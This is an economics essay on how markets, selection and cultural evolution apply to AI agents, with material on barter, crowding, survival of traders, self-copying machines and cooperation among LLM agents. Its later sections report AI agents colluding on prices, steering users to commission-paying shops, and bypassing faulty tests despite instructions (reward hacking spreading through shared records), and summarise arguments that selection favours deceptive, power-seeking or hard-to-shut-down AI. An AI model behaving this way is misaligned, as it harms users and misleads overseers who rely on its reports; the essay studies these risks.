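Barter worked for very small groups, but fewer than half of the attempts succeeded with 8 to 12 agents. Barter is hard because the agent who has what you want must also want what you have. With 12 agents and randomly assigned wants, the chance of that is 1 in 11, so most agents need a chain of swaps. Adding a central planner helped slightly. Imas and Krishnan then let the agents issue IOUs, which people have sometimes passed on as money. The agents discussed the idea sensibly, but their IOUs never became money.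 When Imas and Krishnan supplied an exchange where agents could make bids and offers in money, every agent got what it wanted.

That last result supports less than it seems to. Imas and Krishnan acknowledge that their exchange was frictionless and that prices stayed fixed in a run with eight agents. A fixed price gives no information about scarcity, so those agents benefited from a common place to trade and something everyone would accept as payment. Inventing money in a few rounds is also a lot to ask of a dozen agents, since human societies took far longer.

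Their second experiment, in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, concerns crowding. Simulated customers looked for contractors for jobs ranging from mounting a television to restoring a historic staircase. Each customer cared about six qualities to different degrees, and the simulation scored each match by how well the contractor fitted those preferences, minus a penalty for searching. At first, customers got better matches when they described their wants in their own words and a language model interpreted the text than when they used a standard form.

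Then Imas and Krishnan gave every customer an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Each request took its sender almost no effort but used up some of the contractor's capacity to respond, which is an externality. If contractors had answered as many requests as before, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10%. At 2%, they answered about a fifth as many as before, so the extra requests also reduced the number of useful conversations.

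Prices recovered most of the lost welfare. If it costs £1 to approach a contractor, an agent will contact the three who seem most suitable and not the other 200. The direction of this result is believable because it matches what employers experience when applications become free to send. The 88% figure is much less reliable because it comes from a single simulated market and depends on the cost its designers assigned to each reply. Real contractors would also adapt, perhaps by using better software to sort requests.

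### Who writes the rules

These experiments support a limited version of Gode and Sunder's lesson. Good rules can make up for unskilled traders if the traders know what they want and can refuse a bad deal, but the rules have to suit the traders' weaknesses. An auction that works for people, and even for programs that bid at random, can fail with agents that hold out for the best possible price, so the rules have to be tested with the agents that will use them.

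At present, most of the people writing the rules work for technology companies. Microsoft lists the main standards as Anthropic's for connecting agents to tools, Google's and IBM's for communication between agents, and Google's for payments, developed with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. These standards cover how an agent sends a message or proves that it may spend money. Each marketplace still decides which offer an agent sees first, and the experiments suggest that this decision matters a great deal.

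The company that runs a marketplace may not want the most efficient rules. A stock exchange that earns a fee on every trade has good reason to help buyers and sellers find each other. But a shopping site that sells the top place in its search results earns money by putting something other than the best offer first. That place would be worth even more if the buyers were AI agents that favour the first option. A platform could therefore profit from leaving this bias alone, even though good rules could make it harmless. Competition between platforms limits this only if principals can tell that their agents are buying badly.

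Efficient rules may still divide the gains unfairly. In the orange market, the five traders gain a total of £12 whether Ann pays £3 or £9 for her crate. An agent that bargains badly can lose most of its principal's share even when the market is 100% efficient.

### Where there is no price

Price does not settle some important choices. Most countries forbid the sale of kidneys, and state schools do not auction places. A wage alone does not determine who gets a job, because the employer also has to want that particular person. The economist Alvin Roth, who designed systems for matching kidney donors with patients and new doctors with hospitals, showed that such markets can work well with carefully chosen rules about who proposes to whom, and when.

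These markets can also limit crowding without charging money. The American Economic Association lets each new economist looking for a job send a special signal of interest to only two employers. Because the signals are scarce, an employer can take one seriously. A marketplace could similarly give each AI agent ten requests a week. But this works only if an agent can't get another ten by registering under a new name, which requires the kind of identity system that Hadfield and Koh want.

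### What fixed preferences leave out

Economists of the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged, have a more basic objection to experiments like Gode and Sunder's. The experimenters told every trader what the good was worth. In a real market, people often don't know what they want until they see what is available and what it costs, and sellers don't know the cheapest way to make something until a rival forces them to look for it. This is why Hayek called competition a discovery procedure. On this view, agents that carry out fixed preferences might allocate existing goods very efficiently and still discover nothing. For example, an agent told to find the cheapest flight to Edinburgh won't learn that its owner would have enjoyed the train more.

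*Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (Kiesling, 2026) answers part of this objection. It summarizes a paper that the economist Lynne Kiesling wrote with the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin. Hayek's knowledge problem is that no single mind can gather all the scattered and half-conscious knowledge that an economy uses. They argue that AI agents move this problem into the relationship between a person and the agent acting for her, rather than removing it. They therefore treat the two as a single market participant. The person sets some priorities, the agent acts on them, and she corrects it when she sees a result she didn't intend. Discovery continues through these corrections, provided that she trusts the agent enough to delegate to it.

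Kiesling's main example is a household whose agent charges an electric car, runs a heat pump and buys electricity at prices that change through the day. McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin describe a test platform that turns the owner's preferences into bids. A thermostat might offer a lot for power when the house is cold and very little when it is nearly warm enough. The local price then determines which devices run.

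Bids like these carry much more information than an instruction without a price. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, wholesale electricity reached $9 per kilowatt-hour. An agent told only to have the car fully charged by morning could have paid $450 for 50 kilowatt-hours, even though its owner would gladly have taken the bus instead. Her instruction didn't include a price, so the agent could not tell when charging had become a bad deal.

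The reply works only if people see enough to correct their agents. A family that wakes to a charged car and a lower bill may never find out that running the dishwasher at midnight would have saved another £10 a month, because the price went only to the agent. An agent could report such trade-offs, for instance that keeping the house at 21°C instead of 20°C added £14 to last month's bill. That would restore some of the feedback, but reading the reports would take some of the attention that the family hoped to save by delegating.

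## Profit and loss as a filter on behaviour

Price signals work only if somebody sees a price and responds sensibly. Profit and loss can change an economy even when nobody responds this way, because a firm that keeps losing money has to close regardless of what its owners think. This process, which economists call market selection, shifts resources from participants that lose money to those that profit.

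### Selection without good judgment

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might admire the drivers' foresight, although they were just lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, even though no driver has changed route.

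Alchian thought firms cannot know in advance which plan will earn the most. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors", whatever reasoning or motive produced the profits. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) explains that economists can therefore treat firms as if they maximized profit, even though real firms can't, because the firms suited to the market are the ones that survive.

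Milton Friedman similarly argued in 1953 that a firm may act out of habit or by chance, but will tend to lose resources unless its behaviour resembles profit-maximizing. He also argued that speculators who destabilize a currency must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money.

In 1962 Gary Becker showed that limited budgets can make demand orderly even when people choose at random. Suppose households have £60 each and divide it randomly between tea and coffee. On average they spend £30 on tea, which buys ten packets at £3 or five at £6. Demand falls when the price rises, as standard theory predicts, although nobody has compared prices. Some of these households buy tea even though they dislike it, so demand can respond to prices without people getting what they want.

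The economist Sidney Winter took the evolutionary idea seriously, and in the 1960s and 1970s he pointed out that it depends on demanding conditions. A firm's behaviour has to persist, or the profits from a good policy will go to a firm that no longer follows it. Profitable firms also have to grow in proportion to their profits. If the owners spend the profits on themselves instead, the mix of behaviour in the market doesn't change.

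Winter also requires the environment to change slowly. Suppose a well-run firm with 1% of a market grows by 10% a year while its rivals grow by 5%. It would take about 99 years to reach half the market, and by then a new technology will probably have changed what counts as well run.

AI agents could meet the first two requirements better than firms do. An operator who tries a hundred agents can copy the most profitable one the same day, and the copies will behave like the original until the provider updates the model. Agents are less likely to have an environment that changes slowly, because which behaviour is profitable for one agent depends on what the other agents do, and that can change with every new model.

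### Betting on the truth

Economists have tested the selection argument most precisely for traders who bet on uncertain events. The model in *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works like this. Each day, traders can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay £1 if it stays dry. Ann and Ben start with equal wealth and save the same fraction of it each day. Each divides these savings between the two kinds of ticket according to how likely they think rain is. Ann correctly believes the chance is 0.6, while Ben believes it is 0.5.

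When it rains, Ann's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it stays dry, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of this ratio is

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02 per day.

After 100 days with 60 days of rain, Ann is about 7.5 times as rich as Ben.

The same calculation works for any beliefs. If q is the true chance and qᵢ is what trader i believes, the size of her error is

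Dᵢ = q ln(q/qᵢ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − qᵢ)).

This error is zero for Ann and about 0.02 for Ben. On average, the more accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's grows at a rate equal to the difference between their errors.

Prices improve as wealth moves between the traders. The price of a rain ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it starts at 55p and reaches about 59p after those 100 days. Blume and Easley point out that a good statistician would learn the same way. If she started with equal confidence in Ann's and Ben's forecasts and updated by Bayes' rule, her confidence in each would always match that trader's share of the wealth.

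This learning is slow and depends on luck. With true odds of 0.6, Ben has an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 days. Selection alone also can't make prices more accurate than the best trader. If everyone is wrong, prices settle on the least wrong belief. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that prices can be more accurate than this when traders also learn from them.

### When accurate traders lose out

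Ann's success also depends on how much she and Ben save. In Blume and Easley's model, each trader has a survival index, ln βᵢ − Dᵢ, where βᵢ is the fraction of wealth the trader saves and Dᵢ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses almost all their wealth. If Ann saves 95% of her wealth each day and Ben saves 98% of his, her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.040. Ben then takes over the market, and the price of a rain ticket settles at his mistaken estimate of 50p.

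The result also requires complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that matters. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that only patience and beliefs determine who survives in such markets. In incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can matter too, and the most accurate traders may disappear. If nobody sells rain tickets, Ann can't profit from knowing more about rain. A mistaken belief can even help someone survive, for instance if an exaggerated fear of poverty makes them save more.

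In 1990 the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann gave another reason to doubt that mistakes always lose money. They studied "noise traders", who trade on moods and rumours. If noise traders push a share price too high, an informed investor can bet that it will fall. But she loses money if they push it higher still before she has to close her bet, so she bets cautiously. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky shares and can earn higher average returns than informed investors.

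In 1991 the same four economists showed that noise traders who underestimate risk can end up with most of the wealth. Suppose shares are equally likely to rise by 30% or fall by 20% each year, while cash earns nothing. Two investors start with the same amount. One understands the risk, dislikes it and keeps a quarter of her wealth in shares. The other underestimates it and keeps three quarters in shares. After a century with as many good years as bad, the second investor has 2.6 times as much as the first. The first investor made no mistake, since she prefers safety, but the one who misjudges risk now holds most of the wealth.

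Even where selection works perfectly, it works by making people like Ben poor. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which restricting financial markets is better when people disagree. Limits on borrowing, for example, can stop people from betting away their livelihoods on a false belief. Prices may then be less accurate, which is a real drawback, but it can be worth accepting if many people would otherwise be ruined.

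### What is selected among AI agents

When an AI agent buys badly, its principal pays too much or an outsider suffers the damage. The agent itself loses nothing, unlike the driver in Alchian's story, who runs out of her own petrol when she takes the wrong road. The loss therefore affects which agents survive only if the principal notices and switches to another agent, or if a court makes a responsible party pay.

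Selection among agents therefore favours whatever makes money for the people who decide which agents to copy and promote. Suppose one shopping agent finds the best deals and earns its provider a monthly fee of £5 per user. Another steers people towards shops that pay commission, which earns its provider £15 per user each month but costs each user £20 in worse deals. If users can't see the deals they missed, the second provider can spend £10 more per user on advertising and still earn as much as the first, so the worse agent spreads.

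Businesses can judge a pricing agent more easily, since they see their own profits. But profit can come from serving customers well or from keeping prices high. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company could indirectly cause collusion by selling rival firms agents that are good at sustaining high prices together. The firms would willingly buy such agents. In Lee's simulated markets, sellers using Claude Haiku 4.5 made the most profit by charging far above the competitive price, so a manager who chose a model by its sellers' profits would have picked it.

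Alchian's filter could work very well on AI agents and still leave people worse off, because it rewards good service only if whoever chooses the agents gains from good service and can recognize it.

### A small economy in which selection works

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a group of AI agents in which the reward is much clearer. All the agents run on the same language model but have different instructions, and each can do only part of a task. An agent's instructions determine when it offers to act. The highest bidder among those that offer acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for solving the task.

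Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 from the solver | 3 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 from the checker | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 as the reward | 2 |

The planner's payment leaves the system. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8, while the other two still make a profit. But if the solver keeps producing bad work, checkers that bid 8 for it go bankrupt. Nobody then pays the solver enough to cover its own bid, so the loss eventually reaches the agent that caused it.

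Bankrupt agents disappear, and revised versions can replace them. The richest agents are also copied with small changes. A new agent's bid is permanently set slightly above its competitors' bids so that it gets at least one chance to act.

On a test of mathematics problems, the best run with a group of Llama 3.1 8B agents reached 57.0% accuracy, up from 15.9% before training. The average over runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scores working alone. However, the single agent had no length limit, while each agent in the group could write only about 100 words at a time.

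The results in financial research are better evidence. The group averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. Its score fell to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without copies of successful agents, and 26.0% without revised versions of failed ones. In this test, selection and variation mattered more than auctions.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026) reports that the groups contained only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers have not yet done their planned comparison with single models given the same amount of computing, so some of the groups' advantage may come from extra computing.

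The system's design nearly guarantees that it meets Winter's requirements. Agents' bids and instructions stay fixed, and wealth leads directly to agents being copied. Qi and colleagues also prove that the highest surviving bids approach the true value of acting, provided the same situations keep recurring and their payoffs don't drift. Most importantly, an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and mistakes don't harm anyone outside the system.

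Selection by profit and loss can miss collusion. An agent that overbids alone goes bankrupt, but payments between colluding agents cancel out within the group. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that bankruptcy removes a cartel only if its members lose money as a group, so a profitable cartel can survive and even become a monopoly.

### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) reaches the opposite result. In its model, each firm runs one machine on electricity, which is in fixed supply. Machines wear out as they work, so each one has to be replaced. A machine's software determines how many copies of itself it makes before it starts producing goods for people. The best machine makes exactly one copy. But a faulty machine that makes 1.1 copies passes the same software on to all of them, so its descendants increase by 10% each generation.

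If buyers can read the software, markets can contain the fault. The price of machines that copy themselves too much falls to zero, so firms have no reason to buy the electricity needed to make more of them. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest, so they spread. The only stable outcome in that case is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

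Ely and Szentes find that this is the only stable outcome even when buyers can measure almost perfectly what a machine did. Suppose buyers can count a machine's copies to within 0.1, and small errors are more common than large ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies looks suspicious only when buyers overcount by nearly 0.1. If the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero at 0.1, this happens 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all the copies whenever they catch one of these machines, the number of its descendants still grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, each generation. Better measurement makes the faults that get through smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

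However, better measurement also makes the takeover very slow. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-spreading fault would gain only about 0.005% per generation, provided buyers still scrapped everything they caught. It would take roughly 180,000 generations to spread from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. The theorem also requires the likelihood of errors to fall smoothly to zero. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5% of the machines that make 1.01 copies, which is enough to stop the fault from spreading.

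Other assumptions are also open to challenge. The model assumes that doubling all inputs always doubles output, but *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that rising costs could slow the copying. It also suggests that people could offer machines better contracts instead of only destroying bad machines, and that faulty machines might spread at the expense of other machines rather than of people. The model has no government, and its electricity owners keep supplying the machines even when the price of power falls to zero.

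A more practical reply is that buyers can check that software is unchanged without understanding it. They can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of a machine's code with that of a tested version, and if even one character has been altered, the fingerprints will differ. This would catch the copying errors in Ely and Szentes's model. It wouldn't help when one AI system trains a new one, because the new system's code is supposed to be different. The model is therefore much more worrying for AI systems that design their own successors than for shopping agents that a company copies from an approved original.

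### Wild animals or domestic ones

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems can undergo natural selection even if they don't copy their own code. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies make many kinds and build new ones from those that sold well. Hendrycks also argues that competition will weaken human control over which kinds spread, and that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. For example, an agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed not to break it, so it will often earn more. Agents that gain resources and influence, or make themselves hard to switch off, will also tend to last longer.

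Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an AI system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish. Tractors were selfish by that definition too, and they made food cheaper. So showing that selection favours selfish AI in this broad sense doesn't show that people will be worse off. The argument is much stronger for the narrower traits he describes, such as deceiving users and seeking power.

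The most important reply is *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. It argues that AI systems are selected by people who can plan ahead and may choose traits such as obedience and lack of aggression, which makes the process more like the breeding of dogs than the evolution of wolves. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for superintelligent systems that reproduce by themselves without human supervision, which they call going feral.

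Breeders, though, can select only for what they measure. Hendrycks notes that an AI system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful, and the commission-taking shopping agent would pass any test based on sales. Farmers had a similar problem with hens, which can lay well partly by bullying their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir chose breeding stock by the performance of whole cages instead of single birds, and within a few generations yearly deaths in the cages fell from 68% to about 9%. Someone choosing among pricing agents could likewise test how a whole market does when many sellers use the same agent, but a firm that cares only about its own profit has no reason to pay for that test.

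## Slow evolution of rules and customs

Profit and loss determine which firms survive under a market's rules. Hayek thought the rules themselves, such as keeping contracts and respecting property, came from a separate selection process that acted on whole communities over centuries. AI agents will develop habits too, and far more quickly. How dangerous that is depends on how much the older process needed to be slow.

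### Following rules without knowing why

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek opposed the belief that all social institutions are, and ought to be, deliberately designed. He wrote in the same work that man is "as much a rule-following animal as a purpose-seeking one" (quoted in Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*). Children learn by imitation to keep promises and leave other people's things alone, and few ever work out what these rules do for a society of millions. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek added that people often dislike such rules because their instincts suited life in small bands of people who knew one another.

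Later research on cultural evolution supports this part of the theory well. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who experimented would probably drop most of the other steps and slowly poison her family, with symptoms that might take years to appear. The women avoid this without knowing the chemistry, because they prepare manioc the way their mothers did.

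### How good rules could win

Hayek thought that groups that happened to have good rules could feed more people and take in outsiders, so they grew and displaced other groups. He did not think people had adopted these rules because they foresaw the benefits.

Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, objected that a rule's benefit to the group doesn't explain why any individual follows it. If honesty helps a whole village but requires some sacrifice from each honest person, a cheat gets the benefit without making the sacrifice.

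Suppose two villages have 100 people each, with 80 honest people in the first and 20 in the second. In the first village, each honest person leaves 1.7 descendants and each cheat leaves 1.8. In the second, where there is less honesty to benefit from, the figures are 1.1 and 1.2. After one generation, the honest share has fallen from 80% to 79% in the first village and from 20% to 19% in the second. Yet across both villages it has risen from 50% to 54%, because the more honest village grew faster. Hayek's theory relies on this faster growth. But if the villages stay separate, the cheats keep gaining inside each one and eventually take over both.

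Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used mathematical models of cultural evolution to show how a community can escape this. If villagers shun or fine cheats, honesty benefits the individual as well. If newcomers copy whatever most people do, each village keeps its own customs long enough to compete with others. This repairs Hayek's theory, but the process can be extremely slow. In 1995 Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis estimated, from records of how often groups in New Guinea had died out or scattered, that competition between groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single custom.

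Customs can spread much faster if people copy successful neighbours. But *The Evolution of the Market* suggests that we then have to explain why rules survive, rather than why people do. A rule may spread because it is easy to copy or looks impressive, like a chain letter or a fashion, even if it doesn't help the people who follow it.

### Whether survival shows merit

Hayek concluded that established rules deserve the benefit of the doubt and that anyone who wants to change them should have to make the case. He did not claim that rules must be good just because they have lasted. Cockroaches have also survived for a long time, he pointed out, and that gives them no moral value. He accepted that people could criticize and reform traditions piece by piece.

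The economist James Buchanan thought Hayek still trusted evolution too much. In the 1970s he argued that evolution does not guarantee efficient institutions and can just as easily leave people in a trap. Foot-binding was one such trap. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market morality may fail even Hayek's own test of helping groups grow, because it is too weak to hold a group together.

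Harmful customs can also last because nobody connects them with the harm. Around 1900 the Fore people of Papua New Guinea began eating dead relatives at funerals. The custom spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that usually appears ten years or more after infection. By the 1950s kuru was killing up to 200 people a year, mostly women and children, and the Fore blamed sorcerers. Deaths fell only after the colonial authorities suppressed the custom.

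Survival is therefore much better evidence for some customs than for others. Families in the Amazon have prepared manioc for thousands of years, and those who did it badly suffered. The Fore had followed their funeral custom for only a few decades, and it took about as long for it to become clear that the custom caused a disease.

### Why slowness helps

Hayek stressed that culture evolves far faster than genes do, and he did not praise slowness for its own sake. But his theory works only if a rule's effects appear before everyone has adopted it, and if other groups still follow different rules for comparison. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) makes the second point, noting that when rules spread gradually through a population, several sets of them can be tested at the same time.

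Suppose one person or agent adopts a rule whose harm takes two years to show, and the number of followers doubles at regular intervals. The doubling times below are rough guesses.

| How the rule spreads | Time to double | Followers when the harm shows |
|---|---|---|
| Parents pass on a custom | 25 years | 1 |
| Legislatures and courts copy one another | 2 years | 2 |
| Companies release new AI models | 4 months | 64 |
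| Agents copy one another | 10 minutes | Everyone (a million within four hours) |

The third row may even be too cautious, since Meta's Muse accounted for more than half of the agent orders in Forter's network less than three months after its launch.

Rapid changes in custom do little damage when the harm shows just as quickly. If a new way of filling in forms makes payments fail, agents will find out within seconds. The danger comes from habits whose harm builds up unnoticed, such as accepting slightly worse contract terms to close a deal faster.

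Speed can also help end a bad custom. Foot-binding took about a generation to end, but a company can withdraw or retrain a faulty model for all its users within days of noticing the fault. The company is less likely to notice if every agent has the same habit, because there is no group without the habit that is visibly doing better.

### Filtering in populations of agents

A habit can become common through filtering, which removes those who behave differently, or through spreading, in which they are persuaded to change. Several experiments with language models help show how each works.

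Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which a donor could give away some of its resources and the recipient received twice the amount given. No pair met twice, so donors benefited from giving only if other agents rewarded a good reputation. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

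Cooperation grew on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of at least 50% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress, and GPT-4o became less generous. These models are now old. The design also had a weakness, because new agents might have tended to make advice more generous or meaner when they rewrote it, which would change the population without any filtering.

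In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, answered arithmetic questions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced it. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. In a market that instead charged agents for the length of their output, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also skipped the intermediate steps. As a control, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions may by itself have caused some of the improvement in the first market.

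So filtering can be very fast, but it improves only what the market charges for. It can also eliminate the variety that Hayek's process needs. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for length, all the agents left at the end descended from the same founder.

The starting mix of strategies also matters. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four newer models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and successful strategies then replaced others among 12 players. With equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and players sometimes made the wrong move by accident, aggression took over in up to 77% of runs. Chance alone would have produced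 67%, so in these conditions this filtering mostly didn't help cooperation and sometimes hurt it.

The most discouraging results concern large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who told their AI assistants to act either selfishly or for the group, and who tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. In one game, contributions were doubled and split equally among the group, so a member who put in £1 got 50p of it back in a group of four, but only about 3p in a group of 64. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended at 65% and groups of 64 at 4%.

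Willis and colleagues think a small version of Hayek's competition between groups explains the difference. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of cooperators, and they do so well that others copy them. Random groups of 64 are all similar, so no group stands out. The simulated users could not learn who had cheated or choose whom to deal with. Both abilities would probably help. *CoopEval* (2026) suggests that good intentions alone will not be enough, since modern models nearly always chose the selfish option in games without a mechanism to support cooperation.

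### Spreading by example

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) compared the two processes in a similar game. In some versions, agents could avoid partners who gave little, which is a form of filtering. In others, they discussed what to give before each round. Discussion corrected low contributors nearly six times as strongly as partner choice did, but it mainly made group members agree and did not reliably make groups more generous. The models were small and fairly old, but agents that readily agree with one another could settle on a bad custom as easily as a good one.

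*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how far a bad custom can spread among AI agents. Agents had to write programs, and one test for each program was faulty, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions told them not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

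Rejecting the cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and withheld the reward, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, where agents could still learn from them. Of the 172 agents that saw them there, 59 cheated anyway.

Vaid also planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. Warnings worked best before a cheat had official approval. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if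 it was labelled "accepted".

Cheating was unusually tempting in these experiments because nothing else could pass the test, and most of them used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not always spread, but it may also spread outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a recent incident in which OpenAI agents seem to have learned ways to cheat from a message board that other agents were using. The foundation cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

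In Hayek's account, the filtering and spreading of rules support each other because people copy groups that have already done well. Vaid's agents, however, copied a method within one round, long before it could have harmed anyone, and their only sign of success was a faulty test.

### Could simulations replace slow trials?

A company could test a rule and a hundred alternatives on thousands of simulated agents overnight, then discard the bad ones before they hurt anyone. Such tests can find problems that nobody would guess. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one harmless-looking sentence, which said that the system accepts code once it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that hadn't read it.

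But a simulation includes only the harms that its designers thought of. Hayek held, in Wessman's summary, that no legislator can know all the effects of a law, and the same is true of a programmer. Simulated villagers, for example, could discover that badly prepared manioc is dangerous only if someone had already included cyanide poisoning in the program.

The results can also depend on details that look unimportant. Testing the assistants of Willis and colleagues only in groups of four would have given little warning of what happened in groups of 64. When Vaid gave the same networks a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a company that tested only that problem would have concluded that cheating does not spread. Simulations are therefore better at ruling out bad rules than at showing that a rule is safe.

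Companies could run a shortened version of a slow trial. A company might test a new agent in simulation, then give it to 1% of users for three months while everyone else keeps the old one. That allows time for some harms to appear, and the users who keep the old agent serve as a comparison group, but the company may lose customers to rivals that do not wait. The trial also would not slow the spread of habits that agents pick up from one another after release. To do that, a company would have to control what agents see of each other's work, for instance by keeping each submission out of the shared record until it passes a reliable check.

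## Trust and moral restraint that markets do not pay for

Checks work only on conduct that somebody can observe at a reasonable cost. Suppose a plumber can save £100 by not insulating a pipe before he closes the wall. The customer will probably never find out, no contract could list every shortcut, and a lawsuit would cost more than the insulation. She hires him anyway because she expects him to do the job properly.

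Adam Smith tried to explain such conduct in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He began with sympathy, which for him meant imagining oneself in another person's place and feeling a fainter version of what that person feels. People also imagine how they look to others, and so learn to judge themselves as a well-informed observer with nothing at stake would. Smith called this imagined observer the impartial spectator.

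Adam Smith thought sympathy was too weak to restrain people by itself. He wrote that a man who expects to lose his little finger tomorrow won't sleep tonight, but will sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified to sacrifice all those strangers to save his finger, because he knows how an impartial spectator would judge him.

Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the welfare theorems, argued in 1972 that almost every commercial deal involves some trust, and that a lack of trust may explain much of the world's poverty. He also thought trust was hard to buy, because anyone who has to buy it already doubts what they are getting.

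In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published a study based on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin. Firms usually settled disputes by telephone without mentioning the contract or the law. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellation expected to be able to cancel an order if they paid for major expenses such as scrapped steel. The law would often have entitled the seller to lost profit as well, but sellers wanted future orders from the same buyers.

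In 1985 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that economic life is embedded in personal relationships, and that people trust particular people they have dealt with more than they trust institutions or human nature in general. He added that close relationships also create opportunities for fraud, because an embezzler must first gain someone's trust.

### Conscience, reputation and ties

Three things might make the plumber insulate the pipe. One is inner restraint. He would be ashamed not to insulate it, even if he were certain nobody would find out.

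Reputation can also deter cheating. If a worker can save £100 by cheating, with a 10% chance of discovery, and a bad review would lose him £2,000 of work, cheating costs him £200 on average, which is more than he saves. If the review would lose him only £500 of work, the average cost is £50 and reputation is not enough to deter him.

He may also do regular work for this customer. Perhaps she manages flats that bring him £1,500 of profit a year, which he would lose if she caught him cheating. That possible loss can deter him even if she would never tell anyone else. She is also more likely to find out, because she will keep calling him back to the building.

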